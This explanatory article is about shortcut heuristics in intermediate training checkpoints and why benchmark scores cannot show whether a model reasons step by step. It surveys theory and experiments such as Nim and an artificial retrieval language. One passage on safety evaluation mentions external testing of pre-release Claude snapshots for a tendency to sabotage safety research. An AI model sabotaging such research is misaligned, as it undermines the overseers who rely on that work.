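# Shortcut heuristics in intermediate training checkpoints and what they do to reasoning benchmark scores

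## What a benchmark score says about a model in mid-training

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps over weeks or months, and developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. A checkpoint runs like any other model, so developers can test it on the same benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that they use to compare finished systems. Some checkpoints answer multi-step reasoning questions correctly with a rule of thumb, called a heuristic or shortcut, that skips the steps. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell whether a checkpoint used a shortcut or worked the problems out.

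### Training stages and checkpoints

In pretraining, which takes up most of the computing time, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large and varied body of text. Mid-training continues on a smaller, more specialised selection. The term has no standard definition; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes code, mathematics and instruction-style text with general data. Developers use the phase to strengthen chosen skills, and *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling long texts among them. Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant. It often ends with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader or a program scores them, and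 training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

An intermediate checkpoint is any checkpoint saved before training ends, whether or not the run has reached the stage called "mid-training."

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-training used 100 billion, followed by a shorter stage on long documents and then post-training. The team released every intermediate checkpoint, so outsiders can study how the models developed. They warn that scores from the middle of a pretraining run are hard to interpret because performance depends heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. For the smaller model, they could lower the rate to zero at intervals and test the result. This took too much compute for the larger model, so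 they averaged the weights of four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart and tested the average.

### Questions with several steps, and how graders mark them

Multi-step reasoning means reaching a conclusion through intermediate steps, each of which builds on the one before. For example, if Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter, then Walter has 7 and Judy has 9. GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, consists of school word problems roughly like this one, and MATH contains harder competition problems. Other tests require chaining facts together, as in "the birthplace of X's mother", where the mother is the bridge entity, the middle term that the question doesn't name.

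A model can write out its steps before it answers, or it can answer at once and do any reasoning in its internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang et al., 2026) calls these explicit and implicit reasoning. Most benchmarks treat the two alike, because they compare only the final answer with an answer key and report the share that match. This score is easy to compute and leaves little room for dispute, but it gives a correct answer full marks however the model reached it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) observes that model announcements and technical reports routinely present the score as a measure of reasoning.

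A systematic procedure carries out the steps the question requires, so it works on every item of that kind, including new combinations and, within the model's limits, longer chains. A heuristic gives the right answer on many items without carrying out those steps. In the apple problem, one heuristic is to add up every number in the question: 5 + 2 + 2 = 9. This works whenever each person has more than the last and every number matters. If Judy instead has 2 *fewer* than Walter, the procedure gives the correct answer, 5, but the heuristic still gives 9.

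The heuristic and the procedure give the same answer on the original problem, which makes it an agreement item, and different answers on the altered one, which makes it a conflict item. Trained models do show heuristics of this kind. Pan and colleagues describe work by Lin and colleagues on models that treated arithmetic operations as if their order didn't matter. The models did well on problems with a fixed template, but their performance collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the premises.

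### Two models with the same score

Suppose a test contains 1,000 three-step problems, of which 800 are agreement items and 200 are conflict items for the add-everything rule. Model A uses the procedure and gets each step right 92.8% of the time. If its errors are independent and any error makes the answer wrong, its expected score is 0.928³, or about 80%. Model B adds up all the numbers and never makes an arithmetic mistake. It gets all 800 agreement items right and all 200 conflict items wrong, so it also scores 80%.

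The models fail on different problems. A's errors fall anywhere, and it solves about 160 of the 200 conflict items. B solves none of them. Change the mix of items and the tie breaks:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps, one item in five a conflict item | 80% | 80% |
| Three steps, agreement items only | 80% | 100% |
| Three steps, conflict items only | 80% | 0% |
| Six steps, one item in five a conflict item | 64% | 80% |

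The last row shows why longer problems don't reliably reveal a heuristic. A has twice as many chances to make a mistake, so its score falls to 0.928⁶, or about 0.64. B adds six numbers as easily as three, so its score falls only if longer problems contain "fewer" more often, which they may well do. A designer who tested length alone could conclude that B reasons better than A. Conflict items separate the two cleanly, but to write them, a designer has to guess which heuristic the model might be using.

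B's 80% is also a heuristic ceiling, the highest score that a given heuristic can reach on a given test. More practice at adding up the numbers won't raise B's score above 80%.

### Three ways to misread the number

The most familiar mistake is to treat a score as a measure of what the model can do now on items outside the test. B's 80% accurately describes its performance on that mix of problems but is a poor guide to its performance on any other mix. Real scores also change when the items change. Ettinger and colleagues report that the finished 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model scores 80.6 on GSM8K and 61.2 on GSM Symbolic, which replaces fixed GSM8K problems with many controlled variants. That gap does not establish that the model uses a heuristic, because a model like A would also lose points if the variants were harder. Distinguishing these explanations requires checking which items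 the model got wrong.

A reader can also misjudge what more training will bring. If A's accuracy per step rises from 92.8% to 98%, its score climbs to 94%. B, trained for just as long, stays at 80% while it keeps its heuristic, so its learning curve shows a plateau, a stretch of training in which the score stays nearly flat. B may not have reached its limit, because it could still drop the heuristic and begin to carry out the steps. If its accuracy per step were 85% at first, its score would fall by 19 points to 61%, even as it acquired the skill that the test was meant to measure.

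A third question is how the model gets its answers. This can matter even where the other two do not, for instance to a researcher who wants to know whether a network has learned an algorithm. Nwadike and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same architecture, trained on the same data, went through phases of shortcut-like behaviour and of generalization. They conclude that headline accuracy does not show which phase a model is in, and they propose grading the written steps as well as the answer. This helps only if the model writes steps and those steps reflect the computation that produced the answer. Pan and colleagues treat the second condition as an open question.

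For implicit reasoning, researchers have to look inside the network, and they have three common tools for it:

- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a quantity out of a model's activations, such as Walter's 7 in the apple problem. They can repeat this through training: *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) applies probes to 37 checkpoints of a small OLMo model, saved 1,000 steps apart. A successful probe shows that the information is present. It leaves open whether the model uses it.
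- Activation patching tests for use. The researcher replaces some activations with those from another input, say one in which Walter has 10 apples, and checks whether the model's answer for Judy moves from 9 to 12.
- Ablation switches off part of the model to see what that part contributes.

A reader can make one of the three mistakes without making the others. For example, they might use a score to predict later scores accurately but be wrong about the method behind the original score, and for some decisions the prediction is enough.

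### Who acts on checkpoint scores

Teams that choose training data rely on such forecasts. For OLMo 3's mid-training, Ettinger and colleagues mixed 5 billion tokens from a candidate dataset with 5 billion tokens of web text, trained an existing checkpoint on the mixture and tested the result. They usually compared it with a checkpoint trained on web text alone. They tested 25 mathematical sources in 80 runs of this general type and kept five. One of these, TinyMATH, starts from the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark and adds 100 similar problems for each. It raised the MATH score by 13.2 points and the GSM8K score by 13.9.

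A gain like that is hard to interpret. Practice on similar problems can strengthen a procedure for solving them, but Nwadike and colleagues argue that a model which has seen 10,000 questions in the style of GSM8K may solve the next one by completing a familiar pattern. The OLMo team removed benchmark questions from the mid-training data and kept four benchmarks out of development. Those steps guard against memorised answers and tuning to particular tests, but not against a heuristic that also works on the held-out benchmarks.

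There is good evidence that small experiments can pick data successfully. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 text datasets and measured how often a small model's scores identified which of two datasets was better for a model with a billion parameters. Rankings from a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, were right about 80% of the time, and intermediate checkpoints predicted as well as final ones that had used the same amount of compute. But they predicted another benchmark score, on ten multiple-choice tests. If the small model and the large one share a heuristic, the prediction can be right without revealing it. The same limitation applies to *K2-Horizon* (2026), whose developers chose their pretraining mix by predicted scores at full scale, using formulas fitted to low-compute runs.

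Other teams use scores to decide which checkpoint to keep. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) reports that the selection rule often goes unstated in reinforcement learning, and that reporting the best score over a run is a known source of optimistic bias. In its own experiments, picking peak checkpoints instead of one at a fixed point in training added 1.7 to 2 points on average. Heuristics make the problem worse. If B's rule happened to fit 82% of the items in a test, a team that kept the top scorer would discard A. Live trials offer some protection. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a Microsoft team that runs experiments with real users in addition to benchmarks, because the benchmarks do not perfectly predict what happens in use.

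Safety evaluators, who test for dangerous abilities and behaviour, often have to start before the final model exists. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company generally evaluates several "snapshots" from training, then judges risk from the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Experts who probed the model for help with biological and chemical weapons generally used an earlier snapshot without the usual safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the results. Anthropic describes that snapshot as representative of the final model. Outside evaluators also test early versions. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested pre-release snapshots of two Claude models for a tendency to sabotage safety research, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) reports that third parties received an early snapshot to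 test which requests the model refuses.

In a safety evaluation, a plateau caused by a heuristic could do harm, because an evaluator might conclude from it that a dangerous skill had stopped improving. This is an inference, since the direct evidence about heuristics in checkpoints comes mostly from small models and open models on arithmetic and factual questions, and a safety evaluation of a frontier model is a different kind of test.

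### Early in a solution, or early in training

*First Heuristic Then Rational* (Aoki, Kudo and colleagues, 2024) showed that language models rely on heuristics near the beginning of a written solution and become more rational later in that solution. The study tested four finished models, including GPT-4, and their weights did not change during the experiment, so the finding is mostly not about intermediate training checkpoints.

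The apple problem above comes from that study, where it has an extra premise that Judy's mother has 3 fewer apples than Peggy. The premise isn't needed for the answer, but it contains Judy's name, so a model that chooses premises by matching words in the question may use it. When the researchers added a premise of this kind to GSM8K problems, it appeared in 57.9% of solutions by Google's PaLM 2, compared with 18.4% for a random irrelevant premise. For GPT-4, the figures were 35.5% and 21.1%.

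Aoki and colleagues used artificial five-step problems to test when models rely on shortcut heuristics. They gave each model the correct solution up to a given point and recorded whether it next chose the premise it needed or a matched distractor. The models chose the distractor more often when more steps remained, most clearly in PaLM 2 and GPT-4. The researchers suggest that the models can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

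A single model can choose its first step by matching words and its last by working towards the answer, which complicates the contrast between A and B. This is not evidence about whether an early training checkpoint uses more heuristics than a later one.

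## Theory: why training often finds a heuristic first

Theory gives several reasons to expect more heuristics in an early checkpoint than in a late one, though none of them proves this for large language models. They all start from gradient descent, the method used to train the model. After each batch of examples, the training program computes the loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Because gradient descent responds only to the effect of small changes to the current weights, a rule that lowers the loss a little straight away has an advantage over one that would lower it a great deal after many coordinated changes.

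### Simple features

A feature is any property of the input that helps predict the answer. Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to rely on simple features even when complex ones would predict as well or better. The bias can be extreme. In the experiments in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), every feature predicted the label perfectly. The networks still classified perfectly after the researchers scrambled all the complex features, but scrambling the simplest one reduced their accuracy to chance.

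Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) proved a version of this for small networks in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. If a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) can separate the two classes, the trained network depends mainly on the one direction in the data that separates them, even if it could have used many complex features. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extends the proof to some data that no line can separate. Part of the extended proof relies on an assumption about convergence, which the researchers checked by experiment.

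In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) argue that a network's reliance on a feature depends on both its predictivity, which is how often the feature alone gives the right label, and its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. On the 1,000 apple-style problems described earlier, the add-everything rule has a predictivity of 80% and the procedure 100%, but the rule is presumably much more available because it ignores the words between the numbers.

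Hermann and colleagues studied the trade-off by generating data with two features. They kept one feature right 90% of the time and made the other easier to extract by scaling it up. When both were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the larger one. When it was 64 times as large, the networks relied on it more than an optimal classifier would, even if it was right only 85% of the time.

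In their mathematical analysis, a network with one nonlinear hidden layer is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *a*μ, where *a* is the feature's scale and μ is the distance from the midpoint to the centre of each class, which rises with predictivity. Features that are right 90% and 85% of the time have a μ of about 1.28 and 1.04, so by this formula the network is more sensitive to the less reliable feature once its scale is more than 1.24 times that of the other. A purely linear network has no such bias. The proof assumes an extremely wide two-layer network and tightly clustered data, and it approximates part of the network's response with a quadratic, so it gives the direction of the bias but is a poor guide to its size. Predictivity and availability are also hard to separate in practice. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability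 of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the true label.

A heuristic that makes errors should eventually lose its advantage. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, estimate when, by treating learning as data compression. The best rule is the one that minimises

*L* + *N* × *D*

where *L* is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D* is the average number of extra bits that each example costs because the rule predicts it imperfectly. A heuristic has a small *L* and a large *D*. Suppose that the procedure takes 10,000 more bits to describe, while the heuristic costs half a bit more per example. The procedure becomes the better choice after 10,000 / 0.5 = 20,000 examples. The researchers tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, with colour as a shortcut in some of the experiments.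 The switching points they predicted tracked those of real networks, with a correlation of 0.976.

In these experiments, the researchers trained a new network for each dataset size *N*, so the result does not directly predict what happens between checkpoints of a single run. A pretraining run that rarely repeats text adds new examples at every step, so a similar switch is plausible there, but the researchers did not test this.

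Simplicity bias predicts an early heuristic only where the heuristic is the simpler rule, which is not always the case. In another of Marty and colleagues' experiments, the images carried watermarks that were harder to learn than the digit's shape but predicted the label better within the training data. With enough examples, the networks dropped the shape in favour of the watermarks, which would fail on images from elsewhere. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, found a similar order in kernel machines, which are simpler learners than neural networks. In each problem, the learner saw a few examples of a linear rule and had to predict the rule's output on a new input. The training rules all came from a fixed pool. As the data grew, the learner first acquired a general method that worked on new rules, then shifted towards memorising the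 pool.

### Partial credit

Some multi-step computations lower the loss only when they are complete. The standard example is parity. With three independent random bits, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the answer is their product, *y* = *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. Knowing one or two of the bits doesn't help to predict *y*, because the product of the remaining bits is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. The same holds for any number of bits, *k*, so a model that uses *k* − 1 of them scores no better than a model that uses none.

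A heuristic reduces the loss immediately. On a yes/no question, pure guessing gives a loss of 1 bit per example. A rule that is right 80% of the time, used with matching confidence, lowers the loss to 0.72 bits. By contrast, a model that computes the parity of only two-thirds of a string of random input bits still has a loss of 1 bit, because the remaining inputs are equally likely to make the total odd or even.

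In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on a harder version of the task, in which the network has to find the relevant bits among irrelevant ones. There were up to 30 bits, of which up to four mattered. In most designs, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly. They proved that, for one idealised network, the error stays at or above 49% for almost all the time before convergence.

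Barak and colleagues showed that training gradually strengthens the right weights during this plateau, before the score moves, because the gradient differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant bits from the start. A skill can therefore be about to appear even while the score is flat. If the networks had been searching at random, a few lucky runs would have finished early, but none did in a million trials. How long training took depended heavily on the initial weights and much less on which random examples the network received.

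The argument weakens when the training data include the intermediate steps, because each correct step then lowers the loss by itself. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies path-finding in a tree, a diagram in which every node except the root has one parent. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, was trained to write out the path one node at a time. The paper proves that gradient descent teaches even a one-layer transformer to do this, including on trees that were not in its training data. The transformer also learned the harder direction, from the root to a goal, by writing the path backwards and then reversing it.

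Most multi-step questions probably fall between these cases. In the apple problem, a model that has worked out Walter's 7 can already predict Judy's total more accurately, and it gets practice at addition from other training text. The partial-credit argument is strongest when training rewards only the final answer and a half-finished computation doesn't help predict it.

### Rules that fit the training data equally well

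Sometimes a heuristic makes no errors for training to correct. Suppose every training problem contains "more" and none contains "fewer". Adding up all the numbers and following the steps then give the same answer on every training example.

The two rules, *f* and *g*, have the same training loss because they give the same output on every training example. The training loss of *f* is the average of ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) over the training examples, where ℓ measures the error on one example. Since *f*(*x*ᵢ) = *g*(*x*ᵢ) for every *i*, replacing *f* with *g* changes no term in the average. "Output" here includes the probabilities. If one network is more confident than the other, their losses can differ, but because of the confidence and not the rule.

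In Marty and colleagues' formula, *D* is the same for both rules, so the shorter one is still favored however large *N* becomes with more data of the same kind. A single conflict item in the training data makes *D* differ between them, and experimenters can control the share of such items, as in *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026).

A held-out test from the same source as the training data can't distinguish the rules either. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, using a standard guarantee from learning theory. If the shortest rule that fits 100,000 random training examples takes 1,000 bits to describe, with 99% confidence it will be wrong on at most 0.7% of new examples from the same source. The guarantee applies equally to a heuristic and to a procedure, and a learner that picks the shortest rule will pick the heuristic if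 it is shorter. One of their examples is a nested calculation in which an inner result equals the final answer in every training example, so a model can learn to copy the inner result.

Other factors can still decide which rule a network learns. Two rules with equal loss can have different gradients. The gradient for a weight depends on how the loss changes with the output, which is the same for both rules, and on how the output changes with the weight, which depends on how the network computes the output. The initial weights and the order of the examples can therefore steer training towards one rule. The size of the weights each rule needs can also matter, because many developers use weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights and so favours rules that work with small ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small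 transformers on data that fitted two rules, and the outcome varied with the number of layers, the weight decay and the random seed.

The variety of the training data also matters, even when both rules fit all of it. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) analysed a task in which a trigger token appears twice and the model has to output the token that followed its first appearance. Transformers can solve this with an induction head, a mechanism that searches for the earlier trigger and copies the next token. In the training data, the two stretches of filler in each sequence were equally long, so the answer was always the middle token, and a model could reach 100% training accuracy by copying from that position.

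Kawata and colleagues proved that whether the model learns the induction head depends on how much the filler length varies between sequences. They divide the frequency of each length by the length, then take the largest of these values as a share of their total. The share is 1 if there is only one length and about 0.14 for ten equally common lengths from 10 to 19. The model learns the induction head when the share is low enough, because each length puts the answer in a different position. The evidence for any one position is then weak, while every sequence supports searching for the trigger. The proof covers a one-layer transformer after a single large gradient step on each of its two weight matrices.

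### Shortcuts that are always right

A computation can also skip the step-by-step order and still be right every time. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies finite automata, machines that read a sequence of inputs and move between a fixed number of states. A light switch is a finite automaton with two states, and each press moves it to the other state. Following 100 inputs in order takes 100 steps, but a transformer may have far fewer layers. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton exactly with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the sequence length. It can treat each input as an instruction for changing the state, merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, and keep merging the results until one remains. For 100 inputs this takes seven rounds.

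The apple problem has a similar shortcut. Combining "2 more" and "2 fewer" gives "no change", so Judy has 5, the same as Peggy, and Walter's 7 never appears. This method accounts for every step and works on every problem of the type, so it is a systematic procedure. The add-everything heuristic does nearly the same computation but ignores the difference between "more" and "fewer". So a researcher who probes a model for Walter's 7 and doesn't find it hasn't shown that the model used a heuristic.

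For a large class of automata, the number of layers doesn't have to grow with sequence length. For example, parity needs only one layer, which counts the ones and checks whether the total is odd. For the remaining automata, a fixed number of layers is not enough unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, and theorists believe they are different.

These proofs show that exact shortcuts exist, but training may find only an approximation. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 inputs, and for each automaton the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences of the same kind. On parity, accuracy fell when the sequences were longer or contained an unusual number of ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the networks count the ones and then convert the count to odd or even. A random sequence of 100 equally likely zeros and ones almost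 always contains between 35 and 65 ones, so a network trained on such sequences is rarely trained on other counts. Its method is exact for common inputs but closer to a heuristic for rare ones. Transformers that learned to write out the intermediate states, with their attention weighted towards recent ones, remained perfectly accurate in the same tests.

### Large models and mixed data

This kind of theory cannot show whether a large model trained on mixed data goes through a heuristic stage, or how long that stage would last, because the proofs depend on simplifications such as a single task, one or two layers, or one gradient step. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes another common simplification, an infinitely wide network, where learning reduces to a form of regression with features fixed from the start.

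A large model learns many tasks at once, from text that may contain both conflict items and worked solutions. Either could shorten a heuristic stage or prevent it. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining makes complex rules easier to learn later, because the model has absorbed some of the structure they need. Their formula could in principle give the switching point, but using it requires knowing in advance the competing rules and how hard each one is to learn.

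The closest evidence from real language models is about predicting words rather than reasoning. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen compared checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters against simple word statistics. Early in training, the models' predictions most closely matched how common each word is. Later they matched statistics for sequences of two words, then three, and so on up to five. The order was the same in every architecture they tested. Benchmark scores mostly rose after the five-word stage, but the researchers leave open whether a model has to go through that stage first.

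## Experiments in which the heuristic is known in advance

Some researchers build a task around a heuristic they can describe exactly. They can then calculate the score the heuristic would produce, train a model from scratch, and check whether the learning curve flattens at that score. On an ordinary benchmark, a flat stretch has many possible causes, and nobody has a complete list of the heuristics that might explain it.

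### Nim and how to calculate a ceiling

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Mathematicians have known the optimal strategy for over a century, so a researcher can mark every move right or wrong. In *Installing and Obstructing Heuristics*, Villani, Daniels and colleagues pose Nim as a reasoning task in natural language. The natural shortcuts are coarser versions of the optimal strategy that use a less precise remainder than the task requires. The researchers saw performance plateau at one of these intermediate heuristics during training. By controlling the order of the training examples, a method called curriculum learning, they could implant a chosen heuristic or avoid it.

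A simple variant of the game shows where such plateaus would fall. Suppose there is one heap of *n* counters, and each player may take between one and five. The player to move wins by leaving a multiple of six, so the right number to take is the remainder when *n* is divided by six, or *n* mod 6. With 20 counters, that is 2. (If the remainder is 0, every move loses, and the right answer is "no winning move".)

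A model that computes only *n* mod 3 cannot distinguish a remainder of 2 from a remainder of 5, because both leave 2 when divided by three. If the two are equally common, it can be right at most half the time on these cases. Computing only whether *n* is odd or even leaves three possible remainders.

| What the model knows about *n* | Possible answers when *n* = 20 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1/6 |
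| Odd or even | 0, 2, 4 | 1/3 |
| *n* mod 3 | 2, 5 | 1/2 |
| *n* mod 6 | 2 | 1 |

The same reasoning gives the ceiling for any heuristic that uses only part of the question. Call that part *h*. For each value of *h*, the best the heuristic can do is to give the most common right answer, *y*, so

ceiling = Σ P(*h*) × max P(*y* | *h*)

where the sum runs over the values of *h* and the maximum over the possible answers. In the table, every answer is equally common. If a remainder of 2 came up twice as often as a remainder of 5, and the other pairs were just as uneven, a model that knew only *n* mod 3 could always pick the commoner answer and score 2/3.

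A score at the ceiling doesn't prove that the model uses the heuristic, because a model that played perfectly on half of the heaps and failed on the rest would also score 1/2. The wrong answers help to distinguish the two cases. With 20 counters, for example, a model that relies on *n* mod 3 should answer 5 whenever it is wrong.

In standard Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps. The optimal strategy depends on parity. The player writes each heap size in binary and counts the ones in each column. If all the counts are even, as with heaps of 1, 2 and 3 (01, 10 and 11), the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, some move makes them all even, and that move wins. Hiding part of the position can make it impossible to tell who is winning, just as knowing two of three random binary digits doesn't help predict whether the number of ones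 is odd or even.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained Nim programs modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The programs played well on very small boards. On larger ones, the network that predicts the winner often did no better than random guessing, and the programs were proficient only with fewer than ten heaps. Zhou and Riis conclude that the programs memorised positions they met often and did not learn the parity rule. Near the end of a game, exhaustive search could also make up for what the network had not learned.

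A program can therefore win games without being able to find the right move in every legal position, which is why Zhou and Riis distinguish "champion" from "expert" mastery. A follow-up, *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024), describes parity as a useful test of the difference between learning familiar patterns and discovering an exact rule. In self-play, a program that misjudges positions also produces wrong labels for its own training, a difficulty that ordinary language-model training doesn't have. Zhou and Riis argue that the problem is more fundamental than wrong labels, but the result is still weak evidence about models that learn from mostly correct text.

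### A plateau at the predicted height

Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, calculated a ceiling from the layout of an artificial language and then observed models reaching it. Each document consists of about 50 statements assigning values to entities' attributes, followed by a question. Translated into English, a document might state several times that Anna's hat is red, later state once that it is blue, and finally ask for the colour of Anna's hat. The right answer is the latest value, blue. Statements about other people and things fill the rest of the document. The generator makes new documents throughout training, so a model can't memorise the answers.

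Liao and Liang varied the number of times the old value appears, from 3 to 16, and the number of statements between the update and the question, which they call ΔD. They trained transformers with 26 million parameters in 25 settings with three random seeds each, for a total of 75 runs.

One heuristic for this task is to copy whatever value stands at a fixed distance from the end of the document, without reading the question. Every statement takes up four tokens: entity, attribute, value and separator. The question takes up four more. After the right answer come one separator, 4ΔD tokens of later statements and the four tokens of the question. Counting back from the end, the answer is therefore token number

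4ΔD + 6

however long the document is. If ΔD is 1, 2 or 3, the answer is the 10th, 14th or 18th token from the end. A model that always copies the 14th is right only when ΔD is 2, which is a third of the time if the three distances are equally common. In general, the ceiling is 1/|supp(ΔD)|, where |supp(ΔD)| is the number of different values that ΔD can take. It falls to 1/17, or about 6%, when ΔD ranges from 8 to 24.

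Liao and Liang compared the ceiling with the accuracy of five runs that had not yet learned to look up the answer:

| Copies of the old value | Range of ΔD | Ceiling | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 33.3% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 33.3% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 2 to 8 | 14.3% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 4 to 12 | 11.1% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 2 to 8 | 14.3% | 0.2% |

The match is very close where ΔD has only three possible values, but there are only two such runs. Two others reached 70% to 73% of the ceiling, and one learned neither the heuristic nor the procedure; Liao and Liang can't explain why. The four runs with two copies of the old value come from a group that Liao and Liang left out of the main set of 75 because most models in that group never learned to look up the answer in the time allowed.

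An accuracy of 33% could also come from a model that correctly looks up the answer a third of the time. To rule this out, Liao and Liang tested a different part of each document, where a statement repeats an earlier value for the same entity and attribute. Predicting the repeated value requires matching the two statements, and copying from a fixed distance before the question doesn't help. In the four runs that reached a plateau, accuracy on this check was at most 4.6%.

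Every model in the main set eventually learned to find the statements that match the question and retrieve the right value. Accuracy on the matching check rose from under 5% to over 99% between consecutive evaluations, 1,000 steps apart. Models learned this sooner when the old value appeared more often. With three copies, they learned it after 4,200 to 6,100 steps on average, depending on the seed, and with 12 or 16 copies, after about 400. The models that learned quickly never settled at the ceiling, so a model doesn't have to go through a stage of using this heuristic.

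The length of the plateau also depended on the network. When Liao and Liang halved the initial value of one setting in the attention layers, two models trained with three copies of the old value had not learned to retrieve the answer by the end of training at step 16,000. The same change did not affect the timing when there were 16 copies.

Some tasks have heuristics that are even harder to train out of a model. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) studies a graph with *D* arms radiating from a central node. The model has to write out the arm that ends in a given target. It needs the target only to choose the arm, and can then follow the connections outwards. Standard language models score no better than 1/*D*, or 20% for five arms. Frydenlund attributes this to a learned shortcut that absorbs the training signal. Written steps helped a model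 learn the procedure in the tree search described earlier, but here most of them let the model lower the loss without learning to choose the arm.

### One score, different rules

All 75 of Liao and Liang's models finished with an accuracy of at least 99.9%, but they could have used different rules to reach it. Choosing the latest value and choosing the rarest value are coextensive rules in this language, which means they give the same answer on every training example. For example, both rules give the current value of Anna's hat, because the document states that value last and only once, while it repeats the old value.

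To separate them, Liao and Liang edited new documents. They kept the first statement that the hat is red and changed every other "red" to "blue". Blue is still the latest value and still correct, but red is now the rarest. For each document, they calculated

Δ = ln[p(red)/p(blue)] after the edit − ln[p(red)/p(blue)] before it

where p is the probability that the model gives to each answer. If the probability of red rises from 1% to 10% and that of blue falls from 99% to 90%, Δ is about 2.4, although the model still answers blue. A positive Δ means that the model leans towards rare values, and a negative one means that it leans towards repeated values. A model that considered only which value came last would have a Δ of zero.

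The main result for each model is the share of 400 documents in which Δ was positive. Across the three seeds, this share averaged 48% with three copies of the old value, 96% with 12 and 88% with 16. Models trained on more repetition therefore leaned more strongly towards rare values, at least up to 12 copies.

Individual settings were much less consistent. In 13 of the 25, the share differed by more than 30 percentage points between seeds. In the most extreme case, three models that differed only in seed had shares of 10%, 48% and 98%, although the sampling error from using 400 documents is only about 2.5 points. A researcher who had trained only the first of these models could have confidently drawn the opposite conclusion about what the data teaches from one who had trained only the last.

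Liao and Liang attribute the disagreement to the coextensive rules, because the training objective does not push the seeds towards the same one. Unfinished training may also contribute. When they trained three settings for twice as long, the share rose from 45% to 98% in one and from 47% to 79% in another, but barely changed in the third. In the three settings where the seeds disagreed most, however, the gap did not clearly narrow over the last 8,000 steps.

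The timing of the test also matters. In 32 of the 75 runs, the last test before the model learned to retrieve the answer gave a positive Δ in fewer than 20% of documents. These models could not yet match statements to the question, so they were not choosing between the latest value and the rarest. Their results are therefore not evidence of a strong preference for repeated values, which would be the opposite of the average result at the end of training in most settings.

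The copying heuristic may explain this. Suppose a model always copies the 14th token from the end, and in one document that token is an early mention of "red". The edit changes it to "blue", so the model shifts towards blue and Δ is negative, even though the model ignores how often a value appears. Liao and Liang find this explanation natural but could not test it, because they did not know which position each model copied from.

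Waiting until the model can retrieve answers isn't always enough. One model passed the matching check perfectly at step 5,000. Its share of positive results was 23% at step 6,000 and 34% at step 10,000, then jumped to 86% at step 12,000 and settled at 94%. The training loss did not change suddenly around the jump, and accuracy was 100% at each of these points, so two checkpoints from this run could have identical scores even though positive results are a minority in one and a majority in the other.

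### Learning to combine facts

Liao and Liang's task requires a model to find one value. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) instead trained small transformers to combine two facts, as in "the birthplace of X's mother", without writing out the intermediate step. Meaningless tokens represented 2,000 entities and 200 relations between them. The training data included 40,000 single facts, of which 38,000 could also appear in two-step training questions and 2,000 appeared only on their own.

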